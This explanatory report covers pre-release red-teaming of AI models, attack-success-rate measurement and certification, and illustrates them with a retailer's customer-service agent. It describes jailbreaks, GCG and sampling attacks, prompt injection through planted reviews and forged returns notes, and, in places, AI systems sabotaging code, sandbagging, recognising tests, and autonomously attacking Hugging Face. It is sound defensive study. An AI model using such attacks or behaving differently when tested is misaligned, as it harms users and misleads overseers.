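# Red-Teaming AI Models Before Release: How It Is Done, How It Is Measured, and What Mandatory Certification Would Require

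## What AI red-teaming is and what a certificate would claim

Red-teaming is a planned attempt to make a system fail by acting as an adversary would. An AI red team tries to get a model to produce what its developer wants to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon, or to misuse the software it controls. AI companies do this to find faults before they release a model. Several governments and companies now want the public release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, to depend on independent red-teaming. The tests would support a certificate, which is a formal decision by an authorized body that a specified system meets a stated standard.

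### From war games to language models

The term "red-teaming" comes from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using the term by the 1960s.

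Computer security adopted the practice in the same decade. New time-sharing computers let many people work on one machine from separate terminals, so one user's secrets could be in memory alongside another user's program. RAND staff tried to break into early systems on the government's behalf, and other groups of authorised attackers, or "tiger teams", followed. In 1972, a US Air Force panel concluded that tiger teams had succeeded whenever they tried to get round an existing system's controls, and that patching the holes would be difficult, expensive and probably futile, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* describes the same experience with "penetrate and patch", in which more flaws always seemed to appear and some repairs introduced new ones.

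The idea of certifying a computer system grew out of the same worry. At a 1967 conference, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency, which protects the US government's classified communications, argued that an appropriate authority had to approve the software guarding a shared computer. He also wanted designers to keep the critical part of that software small enough to test well. The US government later evaluated commercial products against a set of criteria known as the Orange Book, which effectively took its final form in 1983. Government and vendors invested a great deal in these evaluations before they fell largely out of use. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) presents this history as a caution to anyone who wants to mandate better security.

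Two studies from 2022 brought red-teaming to language models on a large scale. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) automated the work. One language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model the researchers had trained for the task) checked the answers for offensive language. The chatbot gave an offensive reply 3.7% of the time, a total of 18,444 failures. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with a reward for provoking offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the training had settled on one weakness. The researchers warned that their method would not find every failure, in part because a flawed classifier overlooks some.

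*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) used people instead. The AI company Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so the results depend heavily on their habits.

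The term "red-teaming" spread beyond specialists soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year after the release, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then.

### The layers of a deployed system

In an AI product, the developer surrounds the model with other components, several of which can stop harmful use. These and the model's trained refusals are its safeguards. Suppose an assistant can send email, and a user asks it to write to every employee of a hospital, pose as the payroll office and ask for their passwords.

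A classifier that screens incoming requests may detect the fraud and block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the system prompt (instructions that the developer or its business customer places before every conversation) may forbid writing in someone else's name. Even without that instruction, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to turn down such requests. If the model does write the message, a second classifier can withhold it. The email tool may require a person's confirmation before sending to hundreds of addresses. If the messages still go out, staff who monitor accounts for patterns of abuse can close this one after the first victims are harmed, in time to protect others.

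A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. An agent is a model that acts through tools, and its attacker need not be the user. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, to make it act against the user.

Ganguli and colleagues made an early measurement of how much individual layers contribute by randomly assigning crowdworkers to four versions of an assistant. The first was a plain language model. The second had a prompt full of examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third, a filtered version, generated sixteen replies and showed only the two that a scoring model ranked least harmful. The fourth was trained using the same scores. The prompt did not make attacks significantly harder, although the group's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that it worked well. The filtered version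 was the hardest to attack at every size, partly because it was evasive. The trained version became harder to attack as the models grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Models that small and old are a poor guide to how the layers rank today, but the comparison shows that the same underlying model can give quite different results depending on what surrounds it. A test result therefore applies to the whole system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts the system prompt and even the settings for randomness and output length as part of the system under test.

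Practice often falls short of this. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red-teaming examines the model alone and misses failures that arise between the model, its users and the software around it. For some models, though, there is little else to examine, because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can run a copy without the classifiers or account monitoring. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argues that the developer of a dangerous open model would have to train it to resist misuse and find a way to make that training survive further training by strangers.

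### Capability, safeguards and unprompted misbehaviour

Discussions of safety testing often run together three questions that need different tests.

One question is what the model can do. For example, a government may want to know whether a model could meaningfully speed up the making of a biological weapon, regardless of who is asking or what safeguards are in place. To find out, testers have to get past the model's refusals or use a version that doesn't refuse, since otherwise they may mistake a refusal for an inability.

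Another question is whether the safeguards hold against a hostile user or, in the case of prompt injection, a hostile outsider. This is the question red-teaming answers. How much the answer matters depends on the model's capabilities, because nobody can extract expert virology knowledge from a model that lacks it, however weak its safeguards.

The remaining question is whether the model misbehaves when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic described such behaviour as inherently hard to measure, giving the examples of a system that inserts vulnerabilities into code it writes, or that takes steps in a long task that go against what people intended. A red team can stage situations that might bring this behaviour out. But a model that resists every jailbreak could still sabotage an honest user's code, so good results in tests with hostile users are weak evidence that the model is safe for honest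 ones.

### Finding faults, measuring a rate, certifying

Even when people red-team only a model's safeguards, they do so for different purposes. The oldest is finding faults. This doesn't require counting failed attempts, because a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives the developer something to repair.

Chouldechova and colleagues note that AI red-teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings and now increasingly produces numbers, above all the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that testers judge to have been achieved under stated conditions. Suppose testers set ten goals, each a different thing that the system should refuse to do, and allow five attempts at each (the attempt budget). A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether any attempt worked. If the attackers achieve three of the ten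 goals, the attack success rate is 30% and the pass rate, the share of cases in which the safeguards held, is 70%.

With only one attempt per goal, the same attackers might have achieved one goal, and the same system would have a pass rate of 90%. Neither figure means much without a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, and what access, skill and number of attempts they have. In the 2022 Gopher study, for example, the same chatbot failed 3.7% of the time against one way of writing questions and over 40% against another. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* recommends that organisers decide in advance on the threat model, what exactly they are testing and who will be on the team. Testers should also count false refusals, where the system blocks legitimate requests, because a system that refused everything would score 100% and be useless.

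Certification adds a decision to the measurement. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines testing as determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure. A test can end with a number and no verdict. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the same standard, which defines certification as "third-party attestation". Gaia-X's *Attestation* explains that attestation means deciding whether the evidence shows that the object meets the stated requirements, and then issuing a statement that it does. The statement carries no legal guarantee of its own. A law has to attach consequences to it, for example by requiring it before a model can be released.

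A model's pass rate therefore differs from the share of models that pass a certification. If five developers each submit a model with a pass rate of 90%, lowering the required pass rate from 95% to 85% raises the share of models certified from zero to 100% without any change in the models.

### What a certificate has to specify

According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), red-teaming already reassures the public, governments and investors about AI systems. The terms of a certificate would determine how far it justified that reassurance. A working model for those terms is the EU cybersecurity certification scheme for products such as smart cards and payment terminals, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The table's right-hand column gives a plausible equivalent for an AI system.

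| Part of the certificate | EU cybersecurity scheme | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system covered | Product name, component versions and tested configuration; whether the certificate covers all or part | Model version, system prompt, classifiers, tools and monitoring |
| Standard | The Common Criteria, an international security standard, with five levels of vulnerability analysis | The harms in scope and the threat model |
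| Tester | An accredited laboratory; no self-assessment | A named independent evaluator, with its access and time |
| Decision rule | The laboratory and a certification body both finish without objection | A maximum attack success rate, or failure on any universal jailbreak (one technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviours) |
| Period of validity | Five years at most, unless a national authority approves longer | Probably months, given how often developers replace models |
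| What ends it | Expiry, or withdrawal by the certification body | A new model version, weaker safeguards or a new kind of attack |

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a gap in the certification of the IBM 4758, a device in which banks stored cryptographic keys. The device held the highest certification under the US standard FIPS-140, but its examiners had assessed only the tamper-resistant hardware and core software, not the program on top that enforced the banks' rules about keys. Attackers could combine two weak keys into one that the device treated as strong, then use it to extract the others, all without tampering with the hardware. A certificate that covered a model but not its tools and system prompt would leave a similar gap.

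The choice of tester also caused trouble under the Common Criteria, because vendors select and pay the laboratory. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence for poor work, and some laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. The Ingenico i3300 card terminal went on sale with the claim that it had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but criminals could capture customers' PINs from it with a small hole in the case and a paperclip. A licensed laboratory had examined the terminal, but no government certification body had taken part, and the researchers could not find out which laboratory it was. Hiring outsiders does not by itself solve the problem, because under the ISO/IEC definitions an external body that acts for the developer and under its control is still doing first-party work. A contracted red team that takes its instructions from the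 developer would fall in that category, however skilled its members.

The rule on changes may be the hardest part to carry over to AI. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance behind the certificate, and requires a new evaluation after it. Minor changes need only maintenance paperwork, though several together can amount to a major one. New threats can also prompt a reassessment of an unchanged product, and if it fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate. The amendment's examples of major changes include repairs to an exploitable vulnerability. An AI developer that adjusts its classifiers whenever someone finds a new jailbreak would make such repairs all the time, and waiting for a new evaluation each time would leave the vulnerability open. The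 EU scheme partly addresses this by letting the holder deploy a fix for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still evaluating it, provided the certificate covers an approved patching procedure.

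## How a red-team exercise is run, from scoping to retest

Security organisations, government institutes and testing companies have published step-by-step procedures for AI red-teaming. These documents are good evidence of what practitioners recommend, but weaker evidence that the recommendations work. Showing that would require comparing teams that followed them with teams that did not.

One of the newest guides is the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published in October 2026 by OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software. The manual divides an exercise into eight phases, most of which take their names from conventional security testing. Testers first plan the exercise, learn how the system behaves (reconnaissance), and list every point where an attacker's text or files could enter it (attack surface mapping). They then attack the system (exploitation),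 check whether the attack's effects outlast the conversation (persistence), and work out how much damage it could do (impact assessment). The last two phases are reporting and repair (remediation). Another guide, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, follows much the same order, from objectives and threats through attack scenarios to a risk assessment.

Suppose a furniture retailer hires a red team to attack its new customer-service agent before launch. The agent can look up orders, change delivery addresses, issue refunds of up to £300 and send email. It also reads product reviews and the notes that customers attach to returns.

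### Deciding what counts as a failure

The team and the retailer start by agreeing on a threat model with two attackers. One is a dishonest customer with an ordinary account who wants money or other people's details. The other is an outsider who can post product reviews but has no other contact with the agent. Each gets 20 attempts per goal, and neither can see the system's code. The retailer leaves out its own employees because it has separate controls for them, so the exercise will not test what a bribed warehouse worker could do.

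The next step is to write a policy on what counts as a violation. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend doing this before any testing. They write for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, so their guide is partly an advertisement, but their reasons can still be sound. They point out that without scoring rules, two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether anything went wrong. They also recommend listing what to test. Scale's own list for cyber misuse has eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

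Another reason to write the policy first is that once the results are in, a developer has a motive to argue that an embarrassing reply did not violate it, and testers who want to show their worth have a motive to argue that it did.

The retailer's policy lists three violations: issuing a refund without a genuine return, disclosing a customer's name, address or orders to anyone else, and changing someone else's delivery. Rudeness is not one of them. They spend an hour deciding how to classify a case where the agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way but never issues it. The company would lose no money, but the customer could reasonably hold it to the promise, so they decide to count false promises separately.

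### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

Testers can attack a product through its public website, or the developer can give them more access. Their level of access limits the conclusions they can draw.

| Access | What testers can conclude | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether an ordinary user could break the product as it stood that day | Which layer stopped a failed attack, and what the model could have done without it |
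| Version with safeguards removed | What the model is capable of, and, by comparison with the normal version, how much the safeguards contribute | Whether a real attacker could get past the safeguards |
| Logs, including the model's written reasoning | What an agent actually did with its tools, and sometimes why | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Internal documents, training records and staff | Whether the company's own tests and monitoring are adequate, and what went wrong earlier in development | Anything in the documents and conversations that the company keeps back |
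| Weights | How easily further training could strip out the model's refusals | How well the classifiers and account monitoring around a hosted product work |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several of these levels in use. Outside organisations that tested for cyber and biological risks received models both with and without safeguards. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also gave biology experts a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request. The experts worked through their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, since there were no safeguards to defeat. Some other testers could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

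More access helps only testers who have the means to use it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained them further to see how dangerous a hostile user could make them. Few outside the major labs have the computing infrastructure and expertise for this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work themselves. The review lasted several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure, though the assessors were still judging an experiment that OpenAI had designed and run.

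Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that hosts the tests on its own servers could see the questions and train its next model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both sides, and considers cryptography and specialised hardware as ways to do it.

The retailer gives its red team the system prompt, logs of every tool call, and a test copy of the agent with invented customers. It supplies a second copy with the request classifier switched off, so the team can tell whether the classifier or the model stopped an attack. It cannot supply the model's weights because it rents the model from an AI company.

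### People, scanners and AI attackers

A red team needs people who know the harm as well as people who know the technology. The retailer's team has two security testers, a former call-centre worker who saw a lot of refund fraud, and a Polish speaker, because the shop also sells in Poland. Microsoft recruits outsiders for a similar reason, since a team in Seattle may not recognise a scam that is familiar in Warsaw. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes the company's External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify emerging risks. For organisations that would rather buy the service, OWASP publishes criteria for choosing red-team providers and tools.

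A scanner can automate part of the work by sending a model a large collection of attacks and checking the replies. One example is garak, an open-source tool from the chip company NVIDIA. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces it to developers who want to test a chatbot immediately on hardware they already own. A scan requires little more than computing time, and a developer can repeat it after every change. It covers known weaknesses broadly but rarely finds new ones, and a general scanner is not designed to test for weaknesses specific to one system, such as this agent's tendency to treat whatever a returns note says as true.

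Human testers are slower and much more expensive, but they can notice that sort of thing. Their coverage is uneven because they return to the methods they like, and a few prolific testers can dominate the results, as happened in Anthropic's crowdworker study.

An AI attacker is a language model whose task is to break another one. It can write thousands of new attacks and adjust them to the replies it gets. It may also exploit one weakness over and over, as the question-writing model in the Gopher study did. Today's models are far more capable attackers, but rewarding any attacker only for success still encourages it to repeat what works. Testers can also reward variety or give the attacker a different goal each time.

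Only a trial of all three methods on the same system, with the same budget, would show which finds the most new faults for the money. In the meantime, it seems sensible to use them in sequence. The retailer's team runs a scanner overnight to find the known problems, spends its own time looking for new ones, and then has an AI attacker write variations on whatever the team finds.

### From exploration to systematic attack

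For two days the team attacks the agent freely and keeps notes. This covers the reconnaissance and attack surface mapping in OWASP's list. The former call-centre worker finds that the agent accepts anything in a returns note as fact, even text a customer has written to look like a message from the warehouse. One of the security testers notices that the agent reads product reviews when a shopper asks about a sofa. Anyone who posts a review can therefore get text to an agent that can send email, which is an opening for prompt injection.

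These discoveries show where the agent is weak but not how often an attack works, so the team then follows a fixed plan. In the red-teaming guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, testers try individual prompts before they attack the entire system, using automated tools and manual work. Both stages are useful because their results can differ. A prompt may persuade the model to approve a false refund that the payment software then blocks. A model that seems careful in conversation may also act carelessly once it has tools.

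The team writes down twelve goals, of which six concern refunds, four personal data and two delivery addresses. It makes 20 attempts at each goal, 240 in total, and starts a new conversation for each attempt. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a single success or failure is weak evidence. For the same reason, the team completes all 20 attempts even after one succeeds. How often an attack works affects how urgent the repair is and whether others can confirm the attack. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, one OpenAI bounty programme accepts agent hijacking only if it works at least half the time.

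The team also checks whether an attack persists, because a planted review stays on the website after the conversation ends and can affect every later shopper who asks about that sofa. Finally, the testers send the agent 60 ordinary requests, such as a refund for a table that arrived broken, to count false refusals.

### Scoring the request and the response

Scale's guide has graders assess separately what the user asked for in each conversation and how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. They decide the first from the prompt alone, before seeing the model's response, because a prompt looks more innocent after a harmless answer and more malicious after a dangerous one. They judge the second by what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one who receives working code only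 has to find a target.

Together, the two ratings determine whether a finding's severity is critical (P0), high (P1) or medium (P2). The model fails if it gives even a little help with a plainly malicious request, but it fails on an innocent request only if it gives away a great deal. If a user asks for a scanner to check their own code and gets a working attack tool, the finding is medium. If the user named a target and got the same tool, the finding is critical. The model also fails if the user names a victim and it only describes a method.

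Graders score the conversation as a whole, since attackers often split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Graders also ignore cover stories, so a request that begins "I am a penetration tester" gets the same rating as the same request without the claim. To catch false refusals, Scale writes four prompts on the same topic and checks that the model is more cautious with the riskier ones. False refusals matter a good deal in cybersecurity because most people who ask about attack tools are defenders, and a determined attacker can turn to a more permissive model (one open-weight model gave harmful answers to 44% of Scale's prompts).

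The method suits cases where a user asks for something harmful. It needs some adjustment for prompt injection, where the user's own request is innocent, so the retailer's team rates the planted review as the request and the agent's actions as the response.

Two graders score every conversation independently and compare it with the tool logs. In several conversations, the agent announces a refund that does not appear in the logs, and the graders record these as false promises. Under the agreed rules, the attackers achieve three of the twelve goals, so the attack success rate is 25% and the pass rate is 75%. Forged warehouse notes achieve two of these goals, one in 14 of 20 attempts and the other in 9 of 20. The planted review achieves the third in 1 of 20 attempts, when the agent emails a shopper's order details to a stranger. The agent also refuses 3 of the 60 ordinary requests.

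After assessing impact, the team moves the review attack above refund fraud, to the top of the report. Refund fraud costs up to £300 each time and needs a customer account, which the retailer can trace. The review attack rarely works, but thousands of shoppers may trigger it, and the retailer might never identify who posted the review.

### Report, repair and retest

A report should let the developer reproduce each fault, which makes it dangerous if malicious users obtain it. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the research nonprofit Transluce tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. A fault counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, gives malicious users meaningful help towards near-term harm, and has a feasible technical fix. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks, but it treats most weaknesses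 in a model's behaviour and safeguards as a separate category of "behavioral flaws". The two categories are sometimes hard to tell apart, and the classification affects how soon the public hears of a problem.

The retailer changes the refund tool so that it pays only when the warehouse's own database shows a scanned parcel, and restricts the email tool to the address on the customer's account. These limits apply even if the model is misled. A system prompt instruction to distrust returns notes would be less reliable, because a customer might persuade the model to ignore it.

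OWASP's list ends with remediation, but the repaired system still has to be tested. The team first repeats its original attacks, and none of them works. This shows only that the retailer has blocked those particular attacks, so the testers spend two more days designing new ones against the repairs. They achieve one of the twelve goals by getting the order-lookup tool to reveal another customer's address. They also repeat the ordinary requests, and the agent now refuses 9 of 60, mostly because the warehouse scans some parcels late. The retailer restricts the lookup tool and sends requests about late-scanned parcels to its staff, and the team must then retest both changes.

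A second team that wanted to repeat the exercise would need the following record.

| Item | Entry for the retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the agent and the rented model, system prompt, settings for randomness and output length, classifier settings, tool permissions |
| Test data | The invented customers, orders, notes and reviews, as they stood before each attempt |
| Threat model | A dishonest customer and an outsider who posts reviews; no employees; 20 attempts per goal |
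| Violation policy | The text agreed before testing, with examples, including the rule on false promises |
| Access | Test copies with and without the request classifier, system prompt, tool logs; no weights |
| Testers | Four people, with their skills, languages and hours; the versions and settings of the scanner and AI attacker |
| Attacks | The twelve goals and the exact text of all 240 attempts, with where the testers entered each one |
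| Evidence | Complete conversations and tool logs |
| Scoring | Each grader's original ratings and how the two settled disagreements |
| Results | 3 of 12 goals achieved, with the number of successes for each; 3 of 60 ordinary requests refused |
| Repairs and retest | Every change made; no goals achieved with the old attacks and 1 of 12 with new ones; 9 of 60 ordinary requests refused |

If the AI company withdraws the version of the model that the retailer rented, another team can still use this record to repeat the procedure but can no longer check the result.

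### Who controls what outside evaluators publish

The retailer can keep its report private, but a developer that uses outside testing to reassure the public has to let the testers publish something. The value of what they publish depends on who can alter, delay or stop it.

OpenAI's contracts once gave the company a veto over what external testers published. Excerpts printed in its 2025 account of external testing required testers to submit any publication for written approval. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so a tester who found a fault before release could not disclose it without permission. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers did publish reports. It offered to pay all its assessors and said that payment never depended on the results.

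In September 2026, after the public learned that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

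In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

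OpenAI followed in November with four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They will mostly study whether models misbehave unprompted and whether OpenAI would notice, rather than whether jailbreaks work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

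The terms are looser than those of the 2025 contracts, though OpenAI keeps considerable control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out for its own six-week project:

- OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on any request for further access.
- OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control.
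- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which amounts to a veto over that part of the work.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes to it.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Mowshowitz quotes somewhat different terms for Apollo, which is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. Publication may also have to wait, because OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure periods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that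 the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published.

Critics object mainly to the narrow access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But some of the assessors share the complaint. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo considers its own limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and its head of research, Alex Meinke,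 said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

Under the published terms, METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than Transluce or Apollo has at OpenAI. Transluce and Apollo's right to describe their own restrictions is still very useful, because readers who know that OpenAI refused a request or removed some evidence can at least take the missing information into account. Under the 2025 contracts, even the terms were confidential unless OpenAI chose to reveal them.

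### What a sound procedure does not guarantee

Even with good terms and careful records, a test can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, which testers cannot learn by prompting the model.

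Apollo's other concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. A model that recognises one may behave better than it would with real users. The retailer's agent dealt only with invented customers, and something about their names or orders might have shown that they weren't real. One way to check is to compare the agent's behaviour in the test with logs from its first weeks of real service, but the retailer can do this only after the launch.

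The people who run an exercise also limit what it can find. Four testers chose the retailer's twelve goals after two days of exploration. Another team could use the record to repeat every attack they tried, but the record doesn't include attacks that none of them thought of.

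## What an attack success rate measures

The retailer's red team reported an attack success rate of 25%, because its attackers made 20 attempts at each of the twelve goals and achieved three goals. The same 240 conversations support other figures that are also correct but measure different things. The attacks worked in 24 of the 240 attempts, so an attacker with one attempt at a randomly chosen goal would have succeeded 10% of the time. If a goal counted only when all 20 attempts succeeded, the rate would be zero.

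Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They borrow from measurement theory, which social scientists use to check whether a number reflects what it is supposed to measure.

### The quantity behind the rate

A red team's success rate estimates the probability that an attack of a certain kind succeeds, much as the three-year survival rate in a drug trial estimates how future patients will fare. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this probability has a definite value only once testers have fixed the success criteria (which replies count as harmful), the distribution of attack goals (which harmful things attackers ask for, and how often) and the attack conditions (such as the attackers' access, resources and number of attempts). They call this combination a probabilistic threat model.

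Testers can only estimate this probability, using a judge in place of the success criteria and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution of goals. For the retailer, the two graders stand in for its written policy, and the twelve goals stand in for everything that dishonest customers and reviewers might try.

The US standards agency NIST makes a similar point about ordinary AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Evaluators often report an average score without making clear which they mean.

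Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would not meet this requirement, however many patients took part. Measurement validity requires that each test accurately measure the probability it is meant to estimate.

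An attack success rate can meet both requirements and still use a bad definition of harm. If testers defined a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", they could measure how often such replies occur perfectly and still learn nothing about safety.

### One attempt or the best of many

The number of attempts is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose an attack has probability *p* of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

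1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for ten attempts, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100, even though the attack itself is the same. Real attackers can succeed more often than this if they learn from their failures, or less often if the developer closes their accounts after a few blocked requests.

Researchers use several rules to turn attempts into a rate, and the retailer's results show how much the choice matters.

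| Scoring rule | When a goal counts as achieved | Retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | One attempt succeeds, with no picking among attempts | 10% on average |
| Best of *k* | At least one of *k* attempts succeeds | 25% (*k* = 20) |
| Best single technique | The technique that achieves the most goals achieves this one | 17% (forged warehouse notes, 2 of 12 goals) |
| All of *k* | Every one of *k* attempts succeeds | 0% (*k* = 20) |

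Best-of-*k* scoring suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the all-of-*k* rule to find attacks that work reliably. Extra attempts raise the rate under best-of-*k* and lower it under all-of-*k*. Researchers name these rates inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found one research group using "Top-1" for a best-of-*k* rate and another using it for the best single technique.

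They found a mismatch of this kind in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues compared this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. On Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, they reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG.

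But they scored the attacks differently. They ran GCG for 500 steps on each request and judged only the reply to the final string. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 8 replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply, scoring one reply gives a 1% chance of success, while scoring the best of 392 gives 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but the gap between 89% and 31% doesn't show that it is. A fairer test would have taken the best result from 392 of the 500 strings that GCG tried.

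The same problem affects the baseline, which is the success rate of a harmful request with no attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 attempts per request but tried each request without an attack only once. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave each plain request 50 attempts. On Llama 2 7B, with the same 160 requests and the randomness set high, the plain requests reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had a published rate of 0.88 on that model, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6.

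Chouldechova and colleagues caution that their 0.83 and the published 0.88 are not directly comparable because they used a different judge, although they expected the two judges to agree on most replies. Later evidence casts doubt on that expectation. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. The classifier behind the 0.83 counted 80% of the requests as successes. One of the researchers read the replies and put the share at about 42%, though this check was informal and had no written criteria. Some high-scoring replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The 0.83 is therefore probably too high, and plain repetition may not come as close to the best jailbreak as the two figures suggest.

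The basic finding still holds, however. When Nguyen and colleagues tried each of the same 50 requests once, none succeeded under any of their three judges. If the informal count is even roughly right, repeating the requests was enough to get harmful replies to about 20 of them. Anyone who claims that a sophisticated jailbreak works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the request the same number of times.

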